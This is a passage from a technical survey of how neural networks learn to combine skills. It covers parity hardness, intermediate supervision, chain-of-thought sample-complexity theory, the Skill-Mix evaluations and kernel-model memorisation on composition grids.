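Thomm and colleagues also give a theorem that, for some families of problems, networks trained by gradient descent need vastly more data than the best possible learner. One family consists of logical formulas that only one assignment of true and false can satisfy. The training set is a single formula labelled "satisfiable", and the test asks for the value of each variable. A learner with unlimited time needs only this one example, because it can search for the solution and store it. The theorem assumes that a network memorises each example after a fixed number of steps and learns nothing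 useful afterwards. If such a network passed the test after brief training, training it would be a fast way to solve these formulas. That would contradict the standard assumption that P is not equal to NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

In this argument, the network is limited by computing time, and extra examples help only because each one adds training steps. The assumption that learning stops after memorisation is also doubtful, since Csordás and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations can keep rising long after accuracy on familiar ones has levelled off. And the theorem concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't predict how hard a task with three operations and a fixed size will be to learn.

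For H1, Thomm and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro with eight solved examples of PEN. Both scored 0%, with or without a description of the task. GPT-4 reached 19% when it could write and run code, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 70% with a description and a chain of thought. All three models are far behind those of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

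### A theory of why scaling should help

A network that starts from random weights is trained on the component skills only through its sub-task examples, whereas a language model's pretraining data already includes most common skills many times, in many mixtures. With this pretraining, a model can learn from a few thousand examples to combine skills, including skills that those examples never combined. But there is still little evidence that practising skills separately reduces the number of examples needed to learn their combinations.

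Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why pretraining should help. They model a corpus as a huge collection of short texts. Understanding each text requires k skills, which are drawn at random from a long list. For instance, working out who "they" refers to in a sentence about city councillors and demonstrators takes grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of politics. Multiple-choice questions about each text test whether the model has understood it.

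The theory then links understanding to a language model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Part of this loss is unavoidable because people could continue a sentence in many ways. The rest is the excess loss, which Arora and Goyal assume closely tracks the model's errors on the questions. Under the usual scaling laws, increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss.

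Suppose a model fails on 10% of texts, and each text needs eight skills. Nobody knows which texts these are, and the failures might fall heavily on certain skills. Arora and Goyal's theorem limits how far this can go. Let θ be the share of texts on which the model fails. Then at least 1 − α of the skills fail in at most βθ of the texts that use them, provided that

$$k\,\theta\,D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha) > H(\theta).$$

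Here $H(\theta)=-\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$, and $D(p\,\|\,\alpha)=p\log_2\frac{p}{\alpha}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-\alpha}$ measures how unusual it is for a share $p$ of random draws to land in a group whose expected share is $\alpha$.

The proof starts from the number of sets of texts on which the model could fail, which is about $2^{H(\theta)N}$ for N texts. For any one set, the chance that a fraction α of the skills attracts more than β times its fair share of failures is about $2^{-k\theta D N}$, because the skills in each text are random. When the condition holds, this chance shrinks faster than the number of sets grows, so almost certainly no set is that lopsided. The theorem therefore holds regardless of how the model works or which texts it fails on.

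In the example, θ = 0.1 and k = 8. Setting α = 0.2 gives β of about 3.1, so for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than 31% of the texts that use them. If each text needed sixteen skills, the limit would drop to 24%. At the same loss, the guaranteed competence is therefore broader when each text combines more skills.

The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining the texts at random into pairs and counting a joined text as a failure if either half fails. If scaling has cut the failure rate for single texts to 5%, at most 10% of the joined texts fail. Each joined text contains sixteen random skills, or eight random pairs of skills, so the same calculation shows that at least 80% of skill pairs fail in no more than 31% of the joined texts that use them. Tenfold scaling thus gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had before. Hundredfold scaling does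 the same for sets of four skills, and thousandfold scaling for sets of eight.

Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that handles single skills well after training on $10^{10}$ tokens. With $10^{13}$ tokens, it should handle most sets of eight skills. There are more than $10^{27}$ such sets, so nearly all of them must be missing from the training data.

A thousand times more data is a small increase for that many combinations. However, the theory takes the fall in loss from the scaling laws without explaining how training achieves it, and any reuse of skills would happen during training. It also guarantees competence only on text like the training text, and it assumes that texts draw their skills at random, which real texts don't. The model in the theory never practises a skill on its own, because every text mixes several. The theory therefore supports learning from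 varied mixtures, but it doesn't cover whether training on separate parts would reduce the data needed.

### Testing combinations of language skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can combine skills in ways they are unlikely to have seen before. It used 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test, k skills and a topic are picked at random, and the model must write a text on that topic that illustrates all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Another language model grades the text, giving one point for each skill and up to three more for relevance, sense and length. Models get three attempts at each combination, and only the best counts.

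| Model | Two skills | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The figures are the shares of combinations that GPT-4, as grader, gave full marks. Within a model family, larger models generally did better, as Arora and Goyal's theory predicts. The test is hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question.

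Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of GPT-4's successes were new combinations. They removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright. By their estimate, in a large public text collection of at most 50 billion sentences, the remaining skills appeared on average in at most 1.44% of sentences, and the topics in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently, at most 7% of the random five-skill combinations can appear in the collection, because $0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times 5\times10^{10}$ is about 0.07. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes were new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% of combinations can appear in the collection, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8%.

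OpenAI has kept GPT-4's training data secret, so the public collection is only a stand-in. If the real data was twice as large, the limit for five skills would rise to 14% and the argument would fail, but the six-skill result would hold even for a collection many times larger. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, and Yu and colleagues found that models tend to favour answers from their own family. However, GPT-4's grades differed less from the human average than the human graders differed from one another.

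This is good evidence that a pretrained model can combine skills in new ways, but nobody measured how much knowing each of the six skills reduced the training GPT-4 needed to combine them.

### Teaching a pretrained model to combine

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, came closer to measuring this. They had GPT-4 write texts illustrating one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 that earned full marks, and trained two smaller models on them. Of the 101 skills, 53 appeared in combinations. The other 48, including reasoning and common sense, appeared only in single-skill texts. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-13B-Chat earned full marks on combinations of those 48 skills.

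| Extra training texts | One skill | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| 4,077 with one skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| 10,354 with one or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| 13,957 with one to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single-skill texts nearly doubled the model's performance on single skills but barely improved its performance on combinations of three. On the 53 other skills, it didn't improve even combinations of two. The second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gained more from single-skill texts, which raised its score on three held-out skills from 8% to 20%, but training on combinations raised it to 49%.

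LLaMA-2 learned more per example from texts that combined more skills. After training on a random sample of 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, it succeeded 30% of the time at combining three skills drawn from the full list and 11% of the time at combining four. After training on 10,354 texts with at most two skills, the rates were 17% and 1%. This fits Arora and Goyal's prediction about richer text. The models also improved on skills that the training texts never combined. That result goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, and Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that the models learned a general ability to combine skills.

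Because GPT-4 both wrote the texts and graded the results, Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus, which gave the same pattern and higher scores. They ran each experiment once because of the cost. Every training set also included the single-skill texts, so the study doesn't show whether those texts reduced the number of combined-skill texts the models needed.

### Training on parts or on wholes

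He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on single operations with training on chains of them. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards it only when a checker accepts the final answer. One copy of a model trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Another copy trained for the same number of steps on chains, such as that insertion followed by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

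Training on single operations usually improved a model's performance on them, but the gains carried over poorly to chains of operations. A copy trained on chains got better at chains and was about as good at single operations as the copy trained only on those. This pattern held for three pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It was strongest in a task that required combining separate branches of a calculation at the end. Every model was near perfect on that task's single operations, but the copy trained only on those fell to almost zero on larger problems.

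He and colleagues attribute part of this to errors building up. A model that gets each step wrong 2% of the time, independently, will fail on 33% of twenty-step chains. Single-step practice may also leave out situations that arise only in the middle of a chain. Conversely, a mistake in the first step usually ruins the whole chain, so a model that gets 95% of chains right must get at least 95% of first steps right.

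Thomm and colleagues also found that training on combined tasks helps with the parts, and the two results suggest that a fixed amount of training is better devoted to combined tasks. But He and colleagues trained no model on both kinds of task, so their results don't show whether some practice on the parts would have reduced the training needed for the chains. They cite work by Ye and colleagues on questions that chain several facts, in which training on the single facts mainly made learning faster.

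Separately learned skills can also be incompatible. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) stored each skill as a small block of 20 learned input vectors and left the language model unchanged. One skill shifts the digits of 26647378 to give 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits in that result to give 66747328. Placing both blocks in the same prompt gave the right answer at most 7.6% of the time on average across seven models. Running the skills in separate calls, with the intermediate number written out, raised this to 88–100%.

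A skill trained alongside another learned block combined well only with that block. On one model, the typical pair reached 98% with the block used in training and 12.7% with a different block that performed the same operation just as well alone. Written instructions sometimes combined better than learned blocks. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest tested for editing records, combined instructions nearly matched two separate calls on 16 of 18 pairs of edits to different fields.

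The researchers also tried to repair failing pairs by training on 256 examples of each. The smallest model averaged 90.4% accuracy on the repaired pairs but only 10.4% on pairs whose first skill was new. If every pair needed its own repair, the 9,900 ordered pairs in a library of 100 skills would require about 2.5 million examples.

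## Why training on final answers alone hides the parts

Thomm and colleagues' network needed far fewer examples of PEN when extra losses trained it to predict the intermediate codes. The parity task shows how little signal gradient descent gets from final answers alone. For example, a learner might get strings of 30 random bits, each labelled with the parity of the same five positions, without being told which positions matter.

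There are 142,506 ways to choose five positions out of 30. A wrong choice still gives the right answer on half of random strings, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 25 examples, the expected number of wrong choices left is $142{,}505/2^{25}$, or about 0.004, so the data almost always identifies the right five positions. With 60 positions there are 5.5 million choices, and 30 examples are enough.

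### Why a nearly right guess looks like a wrong one

The calculation is easier if each 0 becomes +1 and each 1 becomes −1. The answer is then the product of the five hidden bits. We score a guess by its correlation with the answer, which is the average of their product over all strings. The correlation is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

Suppose the hidden positions are 1 to 5 and the learner guesses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The product of guess and answer is

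$$(x_1x_2x_3x_4x_6)(x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5)=x_1^2x_2^2x_3^2x_4^2\,x_5x_6=x_5x_6,$$

because every square equals 1. Half of all strings give $x_5x_6=+1$ and the other half give −1, so the correlation is 0. A guess with no correct positions also scores 0. Whatever the wrong guess, the shared positions cancel and at least one random bit is left over. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out, a learner therefore can't use the accuracy of a guess to find out which of its positions are correct.

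Gradient training has the same problem, even though the network doesn't guess whole sets of positions. With squared error, the average gradient has two parts, and only one depends on which positions are hidden. That part is the correlation between the answer and the network's derivative, which measures how the output changes with each weight. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) bounds the size of this informative part. Let $G^2$ be the average squared size of the derivative. The 142,506 possible answers are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of the derivative's correlations with them add up to at most $G^2$ and average at most $G^2/142{,}506$. The informative part of the gradient is therefore typically at most about 1/377 the size of the derivative.

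The bound holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help. Random variation between examples also obscures the signal. Averaging over $m$ examples shrinks this noise by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, so the signal matches the noise in size only after roughly 140,000 examples.

More generally, Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound for methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data. To find k hidden positions among n, such methods need on the order of $n^k$ averages, although on the order of $k\log n$ examples contain enough information to identify them. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) reports a matching result for gradient descent. When k is small and fixed, an ordinary network with one hidden layer can learn from about $n^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table compares the two requirements for 30 bits.

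| Hidden bits | Candidates | Examples that identify the right one | Examples for gradient descent, $n^{k-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 17 | 30 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 20 | 900 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 23 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 25 | 810,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, so only its growth is meaningful. With five hidden bits, going from 30 to 60 bits multiplies the value by 16.

### Enough information, too much computation

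A specialised method can solve the same problem quickly. If two strings differ only at position 12 and have the same answer, position 12 doesn't matter. Random strings rarely differ in just one place, but combining several of them gives equally useful comparisons. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, does this with only a few more than 30 examples. But it fails if some of the answers are wrong, because an error in one string's answer carries over into every comparison that uses that string. Researchers believe that with noisy answers, every method needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k.

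Gradient descent loses the information by averaging gradients over examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) cautions that an uninformative average gradient doesn't prove that training must fail, because the gradients on individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. With a contrived architecture and carefully chosen starting weights, a network trained on small batches can carry out Gaussian elimination. The hardness results therefore concern ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights.

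Such networks do learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, transformers and other designs on strings of 10 to 30 bits, with two to four hidden bits determining the parity, and all could succeed within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed at the level of guessing for most of training and then fell abruptly. The gradient is slightly larger for the hidden positions, so their weights grew steadily long before the accuracy improved. None of a million runs succeeded early, and the time taken depended mostly on the starting weights, which rules out success by random search.

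### Learning a skill through a parity

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested a task that requires a network to learn a separate skill, recognising which way a line slopes. Each input is a set of one or more small images, each showing a straight line that slopes up or down. The answer depends on whether the number of downward slopes is odd or even. One convolutional network gives each image a score, and a second network combines the scores. Training on the final answer alone worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When training also used the correct slope of every line, 2,500 steps were enough for every number of images they tried.

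A simplified calculation shows why the third image makes such a difference. Suppose the second network just multiplies the scores, and early in training each score has a correlation of 0.1 with the true slope, so it is right 55% of the time. The unreliable scores of the other images weaken the signal for improving any one image's score. That signal is a tenth as strong with two images as with one, and a hundredth as strong with three. Detecting a signal a hundred times weaker takes about 10,000 times as many examples.

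Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a similar exponential decline for an idealised version of the task. They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio in their actual network at the start of training and found it was close to zero with three or more images. Researchers who ran a similar experiment earlier had blamed local minima, settings of the weights from which every small change makes the error worse. The newer analysis suggests that weak, noisy gradients are the cause. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards risks the same problem because it checks only the final answer.

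### What intermediate labels change

Slope labels helped in the 2017 experiment, but the theory covered only the failure without them. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that such labels can make an otherwise infeasible task learnable.

The main example is the parity of half of the input bits, where the network isn't told which half. With 32 bits, there are 601 million possible sets of 16. Intermediate supervision adds labels for the parity of the first two relevant bits, the next two, and so on, then for each group of four, and then each group of eight. With the final answer, this makes 15 labels, which the network learns to write out in order. Each of the first eight depends on only two of the 32 bits, and there are 496 possible pairs. Each later label is the parity of two earlier ones.

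Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network trained by gradient descent on the intermediate labels can learn this task, with examples and training steps that grow polynomially with the length of the string. Without the labels, gradient descent that averages over all the data needs exponentially many steps. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error in each label, so if each of the 15 labels is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

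A transformer the size of BERT, an early language model, easily learned the 32-bit task when trained with the labels. Without them, it had made no progress after more than two million training steps, although about 37 examples contain enough information to identify the hidden positions.

The proof extends to every function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data includes the result of every logic gate. This includes cryptographic functions that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient method can learn from final answers alone. But somebody has to supply all these labels, and Wies and colleagues left open whether a few would be enough and which practical tasks need them at all.

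### Testing a system part by part

Splitting a task into parts can also reduce the number of examples needed to check a finished system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made this argument for self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Confirming that a system fails at most once in a billion situations takes on the order of a billion test situations, because a much smaller sample would probably contain no failures even if the true rate were twice as high.

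Suppose the system overlooks a car only when three separate detectors all miss it. If each detector misses at most one car in a thousand and the misses are nearly independent, all three will miss about one car in a billion. By their bound, about 23,000 examples without a miss are enough to establish the one-in-a-thousand rate for all three detectors with 99% confidence. The reduction in examples grows exponentially with the number of detectors, but it disappears if the same conditions tend to make them all fail together.

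This result doesn't apply to a chain of skills like the five string operations. The detectors are redundant, so their failure rates multiply, whereas the failure rates of steps in a chain roughly add. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua thought that training an end-to-end system would take several orders of magnitude more examples than testing it, but they did not prove this.

### The staircase property

A five-bit parity is hard because none of its parts leaves a trace in the answer. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, described a class of functions whose parts do. Compare these two, where each x is again +1 or −1 and the string has 30 bits:

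$$f=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,\qquad g=x_1x_2x_3.$$

When $x_1$ is +1, the four combinations of $x_2$ and $x_3$ give f the values 3, 1, −1 and 1, which average 1. When $x_1$ is −1, the average is −1. No other bit shifts the average of f, so a learner can identify $x_1$ without testing combinations of bits. For g, the four values when $x_1$ is +1 are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the average is 0 whatever $x_1$ is.

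A learner that has found $x_1$ can multiply it by each of the other 29 bits in turn. Only the product $x_1x_2$ is correlated with f, so this reveals the second bit. Multiplying $x_1x_2$ by each of the remaining 28 bits reveals the third. This takes at most 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 checks, while finding the three bits of g means searching through 4,060 sets. If the sum continues up to a product of ten bits, the search takes at most 255 checks, compared with 30 million sets for the ten-bit product on its own.

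Gradient descent benefits from the same structure, though it doesn't run these checks one after another. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network with the same settings on both ten-bit functions. It learned the sum almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length starting with $x_1$, but made no progress on the single product.

A function has the staircase property if, for every term with two or more bits, it also contains a term with exactly one of those bits removed. The function $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ doesn't qualify, because it has no two-bit term. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn functions with this property using polynomial time and data. Their proof covers a network whose units square their inputs and which learns one layer at a time, so the evidence for ordinary training comes from their experiments. They also conjectured that ordinary networks fail when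 the first steps of a long staircase are missing.

If the final answer reveals the simpler parts, training needs no special order, because gradient descent learns those parts in a sensible order. If it doesn't, someone has to supply the simpler tasks, and the steps between them should be small. A learner that knows $x_1$ and then trains on a product of $x_1$ and one other bit has 29 candidates for that bit. If the next task is a product of $x_1$ and four other bits, it has 23,751 candidate sets of four. For the string family, this suggests training on single operations, then pairs, then chains of three, instead of going straight from single operations to chains of five.

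### When the function is fixed in advance

The classical bounds apply to a randomly chosen parity, or to the worst parity for a given method. They can't explain why one particular parity, such as that of all the bits in the string, is hard, because a method could have that function built in. In practice, though, ordinary networks struggle with it too.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà used symmetry to explain this for many parities in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022). If the starting weights favour no position over any other, training has the same chance of success on every set of 15 positions out of 30. There are 155 million such sets, and training can't succeed on most of them, so it must almost always fail on each one. The argument doesn't work for the parity of all 30 bits, because there is only one set of all 30 positions.

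Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, closed this gap for one type of training. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and normally distributed starting weights, trained by gradient descent with added random noise. For every sufficiently large parity, training leaves the network about as good as guessing unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of hidden bits. A network with one more unit than there are hidden bits can compute the parity exactly, so the failure comes from the training. However, the theorem's constants are so large that, with starting weights of standard deviation 1 and a network wide enough to compute the function, it applies only to parities of more than a thousand bits. It therefore doesn't explain failures at 30 bits, though it suggests a possible cause.

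Whether training succeeds can depend on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved that if every hidden-layer weight starts at exactly +1 or −1, the same kind of network can learn the parity of all the bits perfectly in a polynomial number of steps. With such weights, a unit's weighted sum depends only on how many input bits differ in sign from their weights. With four bits, the sum is 4 if none differ, and each one that does lowers it by 2. Whether the number of differing bits is odd or even determines the parity, so each unit already contains the answer in a form that the next layer can use. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, this relation disappears, and they proved that training does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

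### Longer chains of steps

Parity separates information from computation in a single task. Newer theory examines how much information final answers contain when a task takes many steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a language model as one fixed rule that produces the next token from the text so far. The rule runs T times, and the last token is the answer. End-to-end training gives the learner only the prompt and that last token, while chain-of-thought supervision gives it all T tokens.

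The results depend on how rich the set of possible rules is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Learning a single step to within an error of ε takes about V/ε examples, ignoring constants. Joshi and colleagues proved that end-to-end training on a chain of T steps needs at most about T times as many.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of examples needed for end-to-end training can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to the number of steps T, depending on the set of rules. One of their examples shows the largest possible gap between training on final answers and training on full chains. The rule continues a secret sequence of bits that starts with 100 zeros, adding one bit at each of 100 steps, and each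 prompt is 1 to 100 zeros. For a prompt of j zeros, the final token is bit j + 100 of the sequence. Each example therefore reveals one secret bit, and the learner may need to see all 100 prompts. With the full chain, the prompt of 100 zeros alone reveals bits 101 to 200, which are the answers to every prompt.

They also proved that, with full chains, the number of examples needn't grow with T. If V is 10 and the target error is 5%, the basic requirement is about 200 examples for any length, while end-to-end training on chains of 100 steps could need up to 20,000. However, their bound for full chains has an extra factor that can be exponential in V. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives another bound that doesn't depend on T, based on learning from one example at a time, but this bound uses a measure that is infinite even for some simple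 sets of rules.

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the best possible bound for binary tokens, ignoring constants, with a simple method. Li had already proved that bound, but Li's learner has to build an enormous graph for every new prompt and is impractical to run. The new method trains several copies of the predictor on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. A single copy that fits every training chain can still go wrong on a new one, and a longer chain gives it more chances to do so. But the copies tend to err at different steps, so most of them are right at any given step. For 99% confidence, 18 copies are enough for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million.

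These bounds measure the number of examples needed and largely leave out computing time. Altabaa and colleagues, for instance, assume a procedure that always finds a rule matching every training chain, which can be hard to do. The bounds also require every prompt to have only one correct chain, so a theorem with several valid proofs doesn't fit, as Hanneke and colleagues point out.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies sequences of random bits in which the probability of each new bit depends on a weighted sum of the last d bits. For chains of $d^2$ steps, learning the probability of the final bit takes about d/ε examples with full chains and about $d^2/\varepsilon$ with final bits alone, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100, learning from final bits alone therefore takes about 100 times as many examples.

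The gap in computing time is much larger. Full chains allow learning in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method can learn from final bits alone if noisy parities are as hard as cryptographers believe. Together with the linear bound of Joshi and colleagues, this suggests that the exponential difficulty of end-to-end training is computational, since the information missing from final answers raises the number of examples needed by a factor of about T at most.

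### How far the worst cases apply

Parity on random bits is an extreme case, and a small change to the bits makes it much easier to learn. Suppose each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time instead of half, and the answer is the parity of five hidden positions out of 30. Each hidden bit then equals the answer on 53.1% of strings, compared with 50.8% for each of the other bits. Counting agreements over about 20,000 examples is enough to tell the two kinds of bit apart. Abbe and colleagues include parities on uneven bits among the functions with a more general form of the staircase property.

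Many practical tasks probably have visible parts too. In the string family, a network that has learned only that the last operation doubles every letter can get the pairing in "mmooqquu" right. This lowers its error, so gradient descent can make progress before the network has learned the other operations.

A task can be learnable even when it seems to hide all its parts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorise a large map in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. Given the far end of a path, the model had to name the path's first point after the centre, which means tracing back six to ten links. The training data contained only the individual links and, for three-quarters of the paths, the final answer. If the model has to look up each link in turn, the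 number of possible compositions grows exponentially with the length of the path. The transformers still reached up to 100% accuracy on paths whose answers they had never seen, on maps of up to 50,000 points.

They succeeded because memorising the links had also given points on the same path similar internal representations. The models then only had to find, in one step, the first point whose representation was most similar to that of the far end. When the researchers froze the representations at random values, so that training couldn't arrange them this way, the models failed to learn the task. On the largest maps, the training data also had to include every link in both directions.

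## Which combinations the training data must contain

Even when final answers give gradient descent a usable signal, a network may memorise the combinations it has seen instead of learning the parts and the rule for combining them. Networks often do some of both, and the balance depends largely on which combinations the training data contains.

### A grid with one missing cell

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analysed this for kernel models, which compute a fixed set of features from each input and learn only how much weight to give each one. Kernel models closely approximate networks in the "lazy" regime, which are typically very wide or have large starting weights.

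Suppose the task is to add two digits, each 0 or 1, and the training data contains 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1, but not 1 + 1. If the model has one feature for each value of each digit, the three known sums determine the fourth. Changing either digit from 0 to 1 adds 1, so the model answers 2 for 1 + 1.

If the model also has a feature for each whole pair, on the same scale as the others, many settings of the weights fit the three known cells. The table compares three of these settings.

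| Feature | Parts only | Pairs only | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit is 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| First digit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Second digit is 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| Second digit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Pair 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −2/7 |
| Pair 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Pair 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| **Sum of squared weights** | 2 | 2 | 6/7 |
| **Answer to 1 + 1** | 2 | 0 | 6/7 |

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the three known sums, shown in the last column. It divides the weight between the features for parts and pairs, because several small weights have a smaller sum of squares than a few large ones. The feature for the pair 1, 1 never appears in training, so its weight stays at zero, and the model answers 6/7 instead of 2. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. More copies of the three known sums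 wouldn't help, because the model already gets them exactly right.

They also solved larger addition grids, where the training set contains every pair that includes at least one of p chosen numbers. If the chosen numbers average zero, and so do all the numbers in the grid, the model's answer to every other pair is the true sum multiplied by

$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

Here S is the share of the model's representation that goes to each single part. If there are no pair features, S is 1/2 and m is 1. If pairs get the same weight as parts, S is 1/3 and m is p/(p + 1). With equal weights, the numbers from −4 to 4 and only 0 chosen, training covers 17 of the 81 pairs and every new answer is half the true sum. With four chosen numbers, training covers 56 pairs and new answers are four-fifths of the true sum.

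The formula depends on p, the number of different partners with which the model has seen each remaining number, and not on the size of the grid. A part's weight helps to fit every training pair that contains the part, while a pair's weight helps to fit only that pair, so each extra partner reduces the weight the rule needs relative to storing each pair separately.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks to add pairs of handwritten digits, and two other designs to do the same with photographs standing for numbers. The networks' answers to new pairs were again too close to zero, roughly in proportion to the true sum. The error shrank when training included more partners and when the two digits were further apart in the image, which weakens the features for whole pairs. The exact formula did not hold, because these networks' features changed a good deal during training. Fully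 connected networks, however, generalised perfectly when the chosen numbers were −4 and 4, the two extremes of the grid. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the error in ordinary networks well, but not its size.

### Shortcuts and tasks that sums cannot solve

A model can also miss the rule by relying on a part that happens to predict the answer in the training data. Suppose there are 72 cards, each showing an instruction ("colour" or "shape"), one of six colours and one of six shapes. Three of the colours are warm and three are cool, and three of the shapes are round. The answer is yes for warm cards if the instruction is "colour", and for round cards if it is "shape". Training leaves out all 18 cards that are both cool and round.

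A model that ignores each card's colour and shape, and always answers yes to the instruction "colour" and no to "shape", is right on 36 of the 54 training cards and wrong on all 18 missing cards. Lippl and Stachenfeld used a task of this form and found that kernel models got either all or none of the missing cases right, depending on how strongly their features encoded the instruction on its own. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all did worse than guessing.

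Another experiment left out only 8 cards, which added ten to the training set. The shortcut then worked on only 36 of the 64 training cards, and the trained networks did better than chance on the missing cards. Adding even a few combinations to the training set makes networks less likely to memorise the cards or rely on the shortcut.

These kernel models cannot learn some other tasks, however much data they get. If the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, the model's answer to a new input is a sum of values, one for each part and one for each smaller combination that appeared in training. For a new input with two parts, the answer is just a value for the first part plus a value for the second. This does not work for multiplication. A model trained on 1 × 1 = 1, 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 1 = 2 gives 3 for 2 × 2 instead of 4.

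A model that scores a pair by adding one value for each item also cannot decide whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and C are in one group and D and F in another, and the model should give a positive score to pairs from the same group and a negative score to other pairs. The scores of A–C and D–F must then have a positive sum, and those of A–F and D–C a negative sum. But both sums add the same four values, so they are equal. The model can rank items, because it only needs to give each item a number and subtract one from the other.

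The card task also becomes impossible if "hue" is a second word for the "colour" instruction and some colours, such as green, appear in training only with "colour". The model then has a stored value for green after "colour" but none for green after "hue". To answer correctly, it would have to learn that the two words mean the same thing, which a sum of stored values cannot express.

### Two lookups in a row

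In the string tasks, each operation works on the result of the one before it. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version of this with two lookup tables. Each input is three arbitrary tokens (symbols), such as p, q and r. The first table turns p and q into a hidden middle token, and the second turns the middle token and r into the answer. The experimenters fill both tables at random, and the network is trained only on the three input tokens and the answer.

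A network can generalise here by substitution. Suppose the first table sends both (p, q) and (s, t) to the same middle token. The inputs p q r and s t r then have the same answer, whatever r is. A learner that has seen the two pairs give matching answers with several third tokens can treat the pairs as interchangeable. If it has also seen p q u, it can then answer s t u. Chang and colleagues define the coverage of a training set as the inputs that a learner can reach through such substitutions.

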